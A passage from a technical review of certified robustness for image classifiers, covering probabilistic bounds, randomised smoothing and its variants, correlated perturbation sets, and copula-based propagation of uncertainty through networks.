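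To cover the whole box, PT-LiRPA then widens each interval by an amount extrapolated from the most extreme samples. If each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most p, the intervals for m neurons are all correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. The lower bound in the small example becomes −34.9.

Across seven networks, PT-LiRPA's average certified radius over ten images was 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's, with a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent. On one CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087. Randomised smoothing, which instead certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, reached 0.0078 on that network but beat PT-LiRPA on one other. CROWN is an old baseline, and the improvement shrank as the underlying verifier became more precise. In a check on one image, the estimated intervals for all ten outputs of a small network contained the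 exact intervals.

The stated confidence depends on the extreme samples following a pattern that is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. In the earlier example with 784 equally weighted pixels, even 350,000 draws, the number in PT-LiRPA's main experiments, would typically reach only 4.6 of the 48.5 standard deviations, and the extrapolation would have to cover the other nine-tenths. Roy and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they fitted extreme-value curves to their 100,000 random devices. On two of the four tasks, the largest error the curve allowed was smaller than one the search had already found.

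### When is a low failure rate enough?

Webb and colleagues argue that many applications can accept a small risk. A classifier for a self-driving car will almost certainly make some mistakes, but its manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Exact verification rejects both a network that fails at one point and a network that fails on half the box. A failure probability distinguishes between them, and a tester can estimate it for networks too large to verify.

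The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the network runs. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a system that processes a million images a day would make 3,000 errors daily. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) adds that the usual guarantees require both a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. Each needs its own justification, and together they make results harder to interpret.

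The tester also has to choose a distribution, including how the input values vary together. Uniform and Gaussian noise are convenient, but they may not resemble the noise from a real sensor. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead search a family of distributions for the one that causes the most failures. They train a small neural network to generate harmful noise from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, then measure the classifier's performance under that noise.

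The table shows results for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images that it originally classified correctly. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255.

| Perturbation | Answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Learned noise | 76.29% |
| Gradient attack with three steps | 3.10% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 0.00% |

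Wang and colleagues' estimate may be too optimistic, although they call it conservative, because the search can miss the worst distribution in the family. Allowing the noise to depend on the image should make it at least as harmful, since the generator can also produce noise that does not depend on the image. In their tests, however, accuracy was 84.17 per cent with image-dependent noise and 73.25 per cent with noise that depended on neither the image nor its label. The search for image-dependent noise therefore missed a more harmful distribution available to it.

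The team also proved that, if the family includes every distribution on the perturbation set, the lowest success rate equals robustness to an adversary, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation. An adversary can choose that perturbation, so the rarity of failures under random noise offers no protection. The attacks in the table succeeded on nearly every image, even though uniform noise left 97 per cent of the answers correct.

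Webb and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method for perturbations that arise by chance. An attacker who can only try random noise is an intermediate case, because the risk depends on both the failure rate and the number of attempts. If one perturbation in a million causes a failure, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of finding one.

Manufacturing tolerances can call for a worst-case guarantee even without an attacker. Roy and colleagues point out that a finished device sits at one fixed point in the box, and its owner does not know which. If that point is bad, the device has a large error every time it runs, even if such devices are rare. They therefore recommend random testing to estimate how many devices exceed an error threshold, and a targeted search to find how large the error can become.

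## How can random noise yield a worst-case certificate?

Randomised smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random sampling by replacing the network with a different classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies that produce each answer also changes little. Random testing uses the same kind of sampling on the original network, but it only bounds how often the network fails, which doesn't limit the worst case.

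The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be the original network, known as the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each input coordinate. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Let p be the probability of the top class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer at every point within ℓ2 distance

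R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The result holds for any f, whatever its size or architecture.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now cluster around x + δ, with the same spread. The proof uses only the fact that f returns the top class, A, for a share p of the copies around x. The certificate depends on how small A's share could be around x + δ.

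A's share is smallest if f returns A at points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. At a point z, the density of copies around x + δ divided by the density around x is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it is lowest for points far away in the opposite direction. The worst possible f therefore returns A in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and another class everywhere else. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, shows that no other region with probability p around x has a lower probability around x + δ.

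Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The half-space has probability p if its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input a distance |δ| towards the boundary reduces A's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If A keeps its majority with the worst possible f, it also keeps it with the real one.

The four-pixel classifier has a flat boundary. With σ = 0.25, the noise in its margin has a standard deviation of 0.354, so the margin of 0.6 stays positive with probability 0.955. The formula gives R = 0.424, which is exactly the distance to the nearest picture on the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing doesn't change any answers, and the certificate is exact.

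Smoothing does change the answers of a nonlinear network. The one-input network in the previous two sections fails only between 0.312 and 0.322. With σ = 0.1, noisy copies of x = 0 land in that interval with probability 0.00026, so p is 0.99974 and R is 0.347. The certified range includes 0.317, where the original network fails. The certificate is still true, because about 96 per cent of the noisy copies of 0.317 fall outside the interval and g returns the right answer. As Cullen and colleagues point out, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. Anyone who deployed the original network instead would have no guarantee.

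The formula is the best possible if p is the only information about f. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a half-space classifier with the same p whose vote changes, so the certified set is exactly a ball. Extra information can enlarge it. If the runner-up class has probability q, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

and the simpler formula assumes the worst, q = 1 − p. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the two-class formula is useless when p is below one half, while the longer one may still work. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.15, for example, it gives 0.46σ.

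Votes at nearby points can also enlarge the certified radius. If x has a radius of 0.5 and a point 0.1 away has a radius of 0.65, the larger ball contains every point within 0.55 of x. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to enlarge the radius for more than 80 per cent of TinyImageNet images, by 5 per cent on average.

### From 100,000 samples to a radius

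For a neural network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues' program first runs the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 new copies, computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p and puts that bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

Suppose σ is 0.5, all 100,000 copies get the same answer, and the permitted error probability is 0.001. Then

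p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and R ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.91.

No image can get a larger radius with these settings. A million copies would raise the limit only to 2.17. If only 99 per cent of the 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be about 1.15.

The guarantee covers every point in the ball, including points that no sample came near. If the bound on p is correct, no perturbation in the ball can change g's prediction. Because p is estimated from random samples, the bound has some probability of being too high, in which case the stated radius may be too large.

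A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A box that lets every value change by r has corners at an ℓ2 distance of r√3,072 from its centre. The largest such box inside the ball therefore has

r = 1.91/√3,072 ≈ 0.034, or about 8.8/255.

So a unanimous vote under fairly heavy noise is only just enough for the 8/255 box that verifiers commonly use. ImageNet photographs usually have 150,528 values, and at that size the same ball contains a box of only 1.25/255. The ball excludes a moderate change to all the values at once, but it still allows large changes to a few. A radius of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

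Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to 56 pixels wide and divides the noise by four. A classifier that does this can accept four times as much noise as one given the 56-pixel image directly, and get four times the ℓ2 radius. But √d, where d is the number of values in the image, is also four times as large, so the box inside the ball stays the same size.

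### Computation, abstention and accuracy

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026).

A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images. The rate fell to 4 per cent with 1,000 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different winner but not an abstention, and an attacker can make abstentions much more common. Near the edge of the certified ball, the top class may have only just over half the vote, which is too close for a finite sample to decide.

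Smoothing also reduces accuracy, since the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy was 67 per cent with σ = 0.25, 57 per cent with 0.5 and 44 per cent with 1.0, even though they had trained the networks on noisy images. Without such training the method hardly works. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave correct, certified answers at a radius of zero on 63.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images after noise training and on 8.4 per cent without it.

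Several groups have tried to avoid the repeated runs. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote from a single run. Its predicted radius was too large on about a fifth of test images, by roughly 30 per cent on average. Park and colleagues add a correction by comparing the second network's predictions with real votes on a separate set of images, then subtracting an allowance from every later prediction. Their certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from sampling, and after about 100,000 uses the method had saved as much computation as its initial setup required.

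The correction assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the comparison set. Ordinary smoothing does not need this assumption, and an attacker's inputs violate it. The certificate also guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer is constant over the ball, but the system returns the second network's answer, which could differ at an altered input.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network around the input. This cuts the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds, and they report a certified accuracy of 81.1 per cent at radius 0.5 without noise training. These certificates are hard to accept as statements about the real vote, because the reported accuracy at radius zero is 85.4 per cent, while direct sampling from networks trained without noise gave 8.4 per cent. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation,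 but not the error of the approximation itself.

### One noise level for every image

More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. The best noise level σ varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the proof, which requires the same σ around x and around the altered image x + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid guarantees. Under the paper's corrected analysis, σ can vary only very slowly between inputs when there are many dimensions.

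*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) computes the noise settings from the unaltered image and keeps them fixed for every perturbation of it. With the settings fixed, the mathematics is valid, but a deployed system receives only the altered image and would have to compute the settings from that.

The settings include an offset that the program adds to the picture. In an extreme case, this offset could turn every picture into a standard example of whatever class the base network predicts. With the offset frozen, all nearby pictures would get a near-unanimous vote and a large radius, however fragile the network is. In use, an attacker who fooled the network would also change the offset, and the system would return the wrong class with high confidence.

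*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves the problem by certifying the choice of noise level as well as the classification. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level σ from a short list (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10), and its vote gives a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to classify the image and has its own radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, both the noise level and the classification stay the same. Sun, Mao and Vechev also checked their proofs by computer in Lean.

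Each stage gets half the permitted error probability, which reduces the certified radius only slightly. When all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the largest possible radius falls from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. Running both stages took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the image.

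| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 for all images | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 73.49% | 49.46% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 47.98% | 32.17% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 2.15% |
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 39.15% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 2.34% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53% | 45.27% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 3.14% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius shown except zero, but it compares less well with a single well-chosen noise level. A model that uses σ = 0.5 throughout has higher certified accuracy than the dual system at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.25, without the extra fine-tuning the dual system received. The dual system does still certify some images at radii where the σ = 0.5 model certifies none. On ImageNet, however, its lead over Multiscale doesn't hold at large radii. It reached 60.6 per cent at radius 0.5,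 where Multiscale reached 55.8, but only 17.0 per cent at radius 2, where Multiscale reached 25.2.

### The best certified accuracies

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest figures among methods that sample the real vote. Both columns use the best noise level for each radius.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
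|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, is still ahead at the two smaller radii, with 74.9 and 63.4 per cent.

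Much of the progress on ImageNet comes from cleaning up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying them. Since the theorem allows any f, the diffusion model and the classifier can together serve as the base classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures still differ from real ones in ways that cause classification errors, so they trained the classifier on the most misleading examples. Sun, Mao and Vechev's ImageNet system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, for a total about six times that of VGGNet-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

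Smoothing looks much weaker for boxes. Covering a 2/255 box on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8 per cent of images at radius 0.5, close to the 66.04 per cent that α,β-CROWN certified for a network trained for that box. Covering an 8/255 box requires a radius of 1.74. Dual smoothing certified 8.83 per cent of images at radius 1.75, whereas α,β-CROWN certified 35.49 per cent for the box itself.

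For ℓ2 balls, the main alternative is a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues stress that its certificates have no probability of error. Such networks used to be too small for ImageNet, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales them to between one and two billion parameters.

Many papers summarise their results by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" for every picture is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and because its vote is always unanimous, its average radius grows without limit as σ increases. The paper also found that training methods which raise the average make networks less robust on hard images.

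### The noise sets the shape

Gaussian noise gives a certificate for an ℓ2 ball, and other noise gives certificates for other sets. If each coordinate's noise is uniform between −λ and λ, the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the input by δ moves the cube, and the fraction of the cube outside its old position is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁, the ℓ1 distance, is the sum of the |δᵢ|. The top class's share of the vote, which is p at the original input, can fall by no more than that fraction, so it stays above one half while ‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(p − 1/2).

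It might seem that suitable noise could also avoid the √d loss for boxes. Hong and colleagues list a noise distribution whose density falls exponentially with ℓ∞ distance. It certifies an ℓ∞ radius of

λ log(1/(2(1 − p))),

which does not mention the dimension at all. But the noise itself grows with dimension. To keep the standard deviation at 0.5 for each of 3,072 values, λ has to be about 0.00028. A unanimous vote then certifies only 0.64/255, compared with 8.8/255 for Gaussian noise.

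Noise can also differ between coordinates. If pixel i has noise σᵢ, measuring each pixel in units of its own noise turns the problem back into the standard one. The certified set is then an ellipsoid:

Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

With p = 0.977, a pixel with σᵢ = 0.25 can change by up to 0.5 if no other pixel changes, and one with σᵢ = 1 can change by up to 2. The largest ball inside the ellipsoid has radius 0.5, set by the pixel with the least noise. Hong and colleagues also report a figure based on the ellipsoid's volume, which would be 1.0 for these two pixels. This figure measures the set's size but does not guarantee robustness at a distance of 1.0 in every direction.

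Correlating the noise across pixels tilts the certified ellipsoid. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels and σ is 0.25. A unanimous vote gives a radius of 0.95, so all the pixels can brighten together by up to 0.034. If the noise is five times as strong in that one direction and the vote stays unanimous, this limit rises to 0.17, with no loss in other directions. For an ImageNet picture, a full table of arbitrary correlations has about 23 billion entries, which takes a lot of memory to store. Hong and colleagues use independent noise in practice.

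Noise can also be applied to a transformation, such as a rotation, instead of to pixels. A program can rotate an image by random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and take a vote. If p is at least 0.9, the formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees, with no √d penalty because there is only one parameter. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to rotations, shifts and more general transformations. Discrete noise also works. In the general form given by *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), a certificate needs only a limit on how much the noise distributions for two inputs can differ.

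The rotation example assumes that successive turns add up, so that two turns of 9 degrees equal one turn of 18. This is only approximately true for pixel images. In the crude rotation model for the four-pixel image, one turn of 18 degrees leaves 80 per cent of a pixel's brightness in place and moves 20 per cent to the next pixel. Two turns of 9 degrees leave 81 per cent in place, move 18 per cent to the next pixel and move 1 per cent to the pixel after that. A valid certificate for rotation must include a bound on this discrepancy.

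The choice of noise fixes the shape of the certified set in advance, and the vote determines only its size. More samples improve the estimate of p but do not extend the certificate to other kinds of change. Moving the stroke in the four-pixel image one pixel to the right changes all four values by 0.6, an ℓ2 distance of 1.2. This is outside the Gaussian certificate for that image, which has a radius of only 0.424 even when p is known exactly.

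## What does a box get wrong when inputs vary together?

Suppose a network has 784 inputs, like an MNIST digit classifier, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes each one. A natural perturbation set is a box in which every input can change by up to 3σ, since a single Gaussian value stays within that range 99.73 per cent of the time. At the box's worst corner, every input changes by 3σ in the same direction, so a score that adds up the inputs changes by 784 × 3σ = 2,352σ.

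If the noise is independent, all 784 changes stay within the box with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12 per cent, so the box leaves out about 88 per cent of draws. It also greatly overstates the noise's effect on the score, because independent changes mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 28σ, and the score rises by less than 87σ in 99.9 per cent of draws.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, with 1 meaning perfectly in step. If every pair of inputs has correlation r, the variance of the sum is

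784σ²(1 + 783r),

so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

| Correlation between every pair | Draws inside the ±3σ box | Rise in score not exceeded in 99.9% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12% | 87σ |
| 0.1 | 18% | 770σ |
| 1 (perfect) | 99.7% | 2,423σ |

The box suits only the last row, where all the inputs share one Gaussian change and reach the corner together when that change is 3σ. In the first row, the same box omits most of the likely inputs and exaggerates their effect 27-fold. Enlarging the box to ±4.36σ captures 99 per cent of independent draws but exaggerates their effect even more, because its worst corner changes the score by 3,421σ.

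Correlation between inputs can also make a network safer. The four-pixel classifier compares the brightness of two pixels, so a lamp that brightens every pixel equally leaves the classifier's margin at 0.6, but within a box of ±0.2 the margin can fall to 0.2.

### Sets that follow the correlation

Robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions suited to every condition in a given set, offers several alternatives to the box. *Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) builds on designs that El Ghaoui and Lebret, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and Bertsimas and Sim published between 1997 and 2004.

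One alternative is an ellipsoid, or stretched ball:

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ρ².

Here δ is the list of changes and ρ sets the size. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. The ellipsoid is long in directions in which the inputs often move together and narrow in the others. For a linear score with weights a, the largest change over the ellipsoid is

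ρ√(aᵀΣa).

The square root is the standard deviation of the score, so ρ = 3.09 reproduces the last column of the table exactly.

This small ellipsoid is enough for a linear score because only one direction matters. It contains almost none of the draws, since a typical draw in 784 dimensions lies at about ρ = 28. A neural network might fail in any direction, so its perturbation set needs to contain most of the draws. The next table compares sets that contain at least 99.9 per cent of them.

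| Perturbation set | Largest rise in score, independent noise | Largest rise in score, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box of ±4.85σ | 3,802σ | 3,802σ |
| Ellipsoid with ρ = 30.2 | 846σ | 7,530σ |
| Separate limits on shared and individual changes | 846σ (no shared change) | 1,669σ |

With correlated noise, the ellipsoid is worse than the box for this score. It has to be large enough to cover variation in all 784 directions, but a worst-case search can then put all of that variation into the one direction in which every input moves together. The third set avoids this by splitting each input's change into a part shared by all inputs and a part specific to that input. It limits the shared part to 3.48 standard deviations and confines the specific parts to a ball.

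Manufacturing variation often has shared causes of this kind. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analogue circuits that perform a neural network's calculations with electric currents. Manufacturing variation changes the circuit's weights but not the network's inputs. The transistor model has more than 50 parameters, but two account for most of the variation and affect weights throughout the circuit. The team wrote each weight as a polynomial in these two parameters, added a third parameter for the remaining variation, and used the verifier CORA to enclose the possible outputs.

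With ranges of ±3σ, the enclosures contained 97.8 to 99.5 per cent of simulated outputs on four networks. The slowest simulations took about 23 hours, while the verifier took 3.4 seconds for the same network. However, the verifier could confirm fewer correct classifications when the ranges were wide. One network classified 98 of 100 breast-cancer cases correctly on an ideal circuit. The verifier could confirm 96 of them at ±1σ and 95 at ±2σ, but only 27 at ±3σ.

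Another design, the budgeted set, limits both the individual changes and their total:

|δᵢ| ≤ d for every i, and Σ|δᵢ| ≤ Γd.

It has the same form as the convex hull for few-pixel attacks, with the budget Γ in place of the number of pixels. Suppose the 784 changes are independent, average zero and never exceed d = 3σ. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, then limits the chance that their sum exceeds Γd to

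exp(−Γ²/(2 × 784)).

A budget of 105 brings this below 0.1 per cent and reduces the largest change in the score from 2,352σ to 315σ. The guarantee doesn't depend on a particular noise distribution, but it requires the inputs to vary independently. If all the inputs shared one Gaussian change, cut off at 3σ, the score would rise by more than 315σ in about a third of draws. As with the small ellipsoid, the guarantee covers the linear score but does not mean that most draws fall inside the set.

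When nobody knows the covariance matrix, a developer can build a set from data. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues start from a list of candidate directions d₁, …, d_N, such as shifts seen in earlier data or changes that do a classifier the most harm. They choose a few and take every combination

Σαᵢdᵢ, with each αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σαᵢ ≤ r.

The largest change in a linear score is r times its change along the chosen direction that affects it most. Finding the best few directions is NP-hard, but adding the most useful direction at each step achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible average coverage.

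Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues score each observed perturbation u by the largest value of dᵢᵀu, or zero if all the values are negative, and set r to a high quantile of these scores. They prove that a new perturbation from the same distribution will probably score no more than r. The proof requires at least 2,728 observations for a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, when up to three directions are chosen from 50 candidates. It does not assume Gaussian noise or independent inputs.

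However, a perturbation with a low score can still lie outside the set. Suppose there are two inputs, the chosen directions are one unit up or down in each, and r is 1. The set is then a diamond, and perturbations within it change the sum of the inputs by at most 1. The perturbation (0.9, 0.9) has a score of 0.9, but it lies outside the diamond and changes the sum by 1.8.

A developer can avoid this gap by calibrating the distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which determines whether a perturbation is in an ellipsoid. The developer can estimate the matrix Σ from other data. If the developer then measures 999 fresh perturbations and uses the 990th smallest distance as the ellipsoid's radius ρ, the next perturbation from the same distribution falls inside with probability at least 99 per cent.

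### Ellipsoids inside a verifier

A verifier can handle an ellipsoid by adding a linear layer to the front of the network. If Σ = AAᵀ, the layer turns each point u of an ordinary ball into the perturbed input x + Au. The verifier then has to find good bounds over that ball.

SDP-CROWN, the earlier method from Chiu and colleagues, builds its lines over the ball instead of the surrounding box. Suppose that the inputs z1 and z2 of two ReLUs lie in a disc of radius 1 around zero. Lines built over the surrounding square give

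ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Since z1 and z2 cannot both reach the ends of their intervals at the same time, SDP-CROWN can lower the constant from 1 to 0.71. This reduces the bound's largest value over the disc from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum.

This advantage fades when a layer stretches and turns the ball. Let u1 and u2 lie in a disc of radius 1, and let

z1 = 10u1 + u2 and z2 = 10u1 − u2.

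The two neurons are almost perfectly correlated, and their difference, 2u2, never exceeds 2. A box around their values allows a difference of up to 20.1. SDP-CROWN encloses the values in an ellipse whose axes must line up with z1 and z2, which only lowers that maximum to 20.

Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method keeps the formula that connects z to u, so the set retains its true shape in the first layer. Any error that builds up in earlier layers carries into later ones. Bounding the ReLUs exactly over such a set would take too long for a large network, so the method uses a simpler condition that still guarantees a valid bound. As this table of certified accuracies over ℓ2 balls shows, the gain is greatest on networks whose training did not keep their Lipschitz constants small.

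| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 method | 2026 method with branch and bound | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-small NOR | 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR | 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

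These tests used balls, so they do not show how well the method works on strongly correlated inputs. Such inputs may also slow it down, because the program saves time when each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional layer. A layer that correlates every pixel with every other connects each neuron to the whole image.

### Bounds without a known dependence

Sometimes a developer knows how each input varies but not how the inputs vary together. Suppose that two sensors each give a bad reading 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one bad reading is 5 per cent if they always fail together, 9.75 per cent if they fail independently, and 10 per cent if they never fail together. Without further information, any value from 5 to 10 per cent is possible.

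With more inputs, the share of draws that the box could hold varies much more widely. Each of the 784 Gaussian changes has a 0.27 per cent chance of falling outside ±3σ, and these chances add up to more than 100 per cent. Depending on how the inputs vary together, the ±3σ box could hold anything from none of the draws to 99.73 per cent of them. A ±4.85σ box holds more than 99.9 per cent of draws under any dependence, because the separate chances add up to less than 0.1 per cent.

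The box's worst corner overstates the sum of the input changes, however those changes depend on one another. A single Gaussian change averages 3.37σ over its highest 0.1 per cent of draws. The sum of 784 such changes can average at most 784 times that over its own highest 0.1 per cent, so it stays below 2,640σ in at least 99.9 per cent of draws. At the worst corner of the ±4.85σ box, the sum is 3,802σ.

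A copula describes dependence separately from the behaviour of each input. If F1(x1) is the probability that the first input is at most x1, and F2(x2) the same for the second, then the probability that both hold is

C(F1(x1), F2(x2)),

where the function C is the copula. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv, and every copula satisfies

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

For the two sensors, u and v are both 0.95, so the chance that both readings are good is between 90 and 95 per cent. That leaves a 5 to 10 per cent chance of at least one bad reading.

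### Carrying the uncertainty through a network

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, June 2026) proposed a way to carry such bounds through a neural network. A user supplies a p-box for each input and an imprecise copula for their dependence. A p-box is a pair of curves that give lower and upper limits on the probability that an input is at most any given value. An imprecise copula is a pair of functions with the true copula between them.

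The method first converts each p-box into an interval belief structure, a list of intervals with a lower and an upper limit on the probability assigned to each. For a simple example, let two inputs each lie between 0 and 1 with probability 95 per cent and between 1 and 3 with probability 5 per cent. The network's margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2).

The method adds the inputs by taking every combination of their intervals. It uses interval arithmetic to find the range of each sum and the copula to bound that sum's probability.

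| Interval for x1 | Interval for x2 | Range of the sum | Probability, unknown dependence | Probability, independent | Probability, both high or both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 90–95% | 90.25% | 95% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0–5% | 4.75% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 0–5% | 4.75% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 0–5% | 0.25% | 5% |

Only the first row guarantees a positive margin, so if the dependence between the inputs is unknown, the network is correct with probability at least 90 per cent. This lower limit rises to 90.25 per cent if the inputs are independent and to 95 per cent if they are always high or low together. The upper limit is 100 per cent in every case, because each of the other ranges also includes sums below 2.5.

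If the probabilities of the intervals are also uncertain, the method looks up each combination's lower limit in the smallest possible region of the copula and its upper limit in the largest. It also records which combination produced each sum, so when a layer has several neurons, it can calculate a new imprecise copula for their values. The new copula includes any dependence between the inputs and the dependence that arises because the neurons share inputs.

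A ReLU is simpler because the method can apply it to both ends of each interval, as in interval bound propagation. But all negative values become zero, which makes the copula ambiguous there. The method therefore merges all intervals that start at or below zero into one, which loses detail but keeps the bounds valid. For example, the intervals from −2 to −1 and from −1 to 1 become a single interval from 0 to 1.

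After the last layer, the method calculates the margin with one more linear step and adds up the probability limits as in the example. This gives a range guaranteed to contain the probability that the network behaves correctly, for every input distribution within the p-boxes and every dependence within the copula's limits.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented or tested the method. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the lists of intervals also grow exponentially at each linear step. With five inputs of ten intervals each, every neuron in the first layer would have up to 100,000 intervals, and the copula for five such neurons would need a grid of 10²⁵ points. For an MNIST digit with only two intervals per pixel, a single neuron would have about 10²³⁶ intervals. The method will need a way to merge intervals without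 losing too much precision before it can handle even small practical networks.

### When the distribution is known

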